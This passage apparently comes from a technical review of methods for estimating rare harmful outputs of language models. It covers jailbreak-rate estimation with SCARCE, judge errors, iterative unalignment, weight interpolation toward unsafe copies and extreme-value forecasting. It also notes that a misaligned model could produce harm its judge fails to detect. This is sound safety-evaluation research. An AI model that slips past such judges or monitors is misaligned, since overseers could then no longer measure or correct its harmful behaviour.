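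The test on language models concerns jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues imagine a population of users in which a small fraction $\eta$ are attackers. The target is Llama-3.1-8B, and another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, decides whether a reply is a jailbreak. The embeddings are Llama-Guard's own activations on the reply. SCARCE runs subset simulation over a constructed population of these embeddings and estimates the probability that one falls in a region $A$ that contains most jailbreaks. It then converts this to the probability of a jailbreak $J$:

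$$\Pr[J] = \Pr[A] \times \frac{\Pr[J \mid A]}{\Pr[A \mid J]} .$$

The numerator is the share of replies in the region that are jailbreaks, and the denominator is the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. Both come from labelled text. If the region has probability $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and the two shares are 0.9 and 0.75, the estimate is $2 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.9 / 0.75 = 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The test therefore counts points that land in a region of activation space, and real failures affect the estimate only through the correction.

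The best ruler had an average error of 2.6%, but the reference probabilities used to measure that error have an uncertainty of about 28%. Each reference probability is a count of jailbreaks in the labelled attacks multiplied by $\eta$, which a developer with the same labelled data could calculate without subset simulation. The test shows that SCARCE can recover a known rate through embeddings, but not that it can find a rate too small to detect in the labelled data. The test also doesn't measure any gain over direct sampling.

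The correction is also fragile when attackers are rare. With $\eta = 10^{-3}$, each attacker is outnumbered by about a thousand ordinary users. If an ordinary reply is a thousandth as likely as an attacker's to fall in the region, the estimate doubles. The two shares also depend on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they recalculated the shares from labelled examples of the new style.

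Under assumptions about the MCMC sampling, SCARCE guarantees that an estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. A developer who gets an estimate of $10^{-4}$ can therefore conclude that the true probability is probably above $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This lower bound is less useful than an upper bound, which the developer would need to call the model safe.

### When a judge defines failure

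Judging long text usually requires another model, so the estimate measures how often that judge reports a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Even a perfect estimator would return about $10^{-4}$, a hundred times too high, and drawing more samples would not correct the error.

A practical advantage of sampling real text is that researchers can read the hits and may find mistakes of this kind. They would still miss harmful replies that the judge passed as safe. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that their judge fails to detect.

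When the judge's score also decides which partial replies to copy, a search method can amplify the judge's errors, because it collects whatever scores highly, including harmless text that the judge scores highly by mistake. The weights keep the estimate correct for the judge's definition of failure, but much of the computation may go to these mistakes. RareTrap avoids this problem by counting tokens and repeated sequences, so it cannot detect failures that depend on what the text means.

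### Routes that need no activations

A random walk can move through completions in the same way that MHIS moves through prompts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues give each completion a numerical score and use MCMC to sample from several distributions that favour high scores with increasing strength. Neighbouring distributions overlap, so one can compare them pair by pair to recover the original model's probabilities. The paper's experiments measured the readability of children's stories.

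The walk changes a completion a little at a time, so it can miss isolated kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities and report that it found none of those with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. This test, like the comparison by Liu and colleagues, comes from a competing group.

Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and uses the copy as an importance-sampling proposal. Unlike steered sampling, which needs harmful examples to build and tune the steering, it needs no examples of the event because training follows a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original's, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts this penalty based on how evenly the importance weights are spread.

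Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. They used more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$, with independently estimated reference probabilities. For events that depend on the presence of particular tokens and have probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 took only 128 samples. The errors were still large. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were off by at most 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

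This gain is not directly comparable with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report or the twofold gain of Weighted Ensemble. The compute needed for direct sampling rises in proportion to $1/p$, so the same proposal method can look far better at $10^{-8}$ than at $10^{-4}$. Identifying the events also did not require a judge, and nobody has shown a similar gain for harmful behaviour in a large chatbot.

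Another method is to measure how often the event occurs in models whose weights lie between those of the original and those of an unsafe copy, then extrapolate to the original. Suppose the event occurs in 10% of replies from the unsafe copy, 1% from a model a quarter of the way back to the original, and 0.1% from one halfway back. Continuing the trend gives $10^{-5}$ for the original model. The samples are real text, but they come from other models, and nothing guarantees that the trend continues, which is also the risk in reading a tail probability off a fitted curve. Using the intermediate models as importance-sampling proposals would remove the need to extrapolate, but the importance weights would be unstable.

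Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates over prompts. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts on which the failure probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that $n$ independent prompts include at least one with a higher failure probability is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n .$$

If one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10%, a set of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including such a prompt, but a test set of 1,000 will usually contain none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, introduced a method that fits a curve to the riskiest prompts in the test set and extends it to riskier ones. Angell and colleagues explain that sampling enough replies to measure each prompt's risk would have taken too much computation, so Jones, Tong and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten output instead.

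Steered sampling can supply better estimates for each prompt. Angell and colleagues used such estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and rewrites of the same request could appear in both. A forecast for deployment would have to extend from thousands of prompts to billions.

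| Method | What it samples | What it estimates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling | Replies from a steered copy of the model | How often one prompt leads to a harmful reply | Activations, token probabilities and a judge |
| Weighted Ensemble | Replies from the original model, copied and reweighted as they grow | How often one prompt leads to a harmful reply | The ability to continue partial replies, a scorer, and activations for the best results |
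| RareTrap | Artificial prompts made from normal random numbers | How often such a prompt leads to a very long or repetitive reply | Prompts and replies only, plus the embeddings of a surrogate |
| SCARCE, in its language test | Embeddings of replies | How often a jailbreak occurs among users with a given share of attackers | Labelled replies and the judge's activations |
| MCMC over completions | Completions changed a little at a time | How a score is distributed over a model's completions | Samples from the model and a numerical score |
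| Iterative unalignment | Replies from a retrained copy of the model | How often one prompt leads to a defined event | Weights, gradients and a smooth training signal |
| Weight interpolation | Replies from models between the original and an unsafe copy | How often one prompt leads to a defined event | Both sets of weights |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Prompts, with a risk estimate for each | The chance that a larger set of prompts includes a very risky one | Whatever the estimate for each prompt needs |
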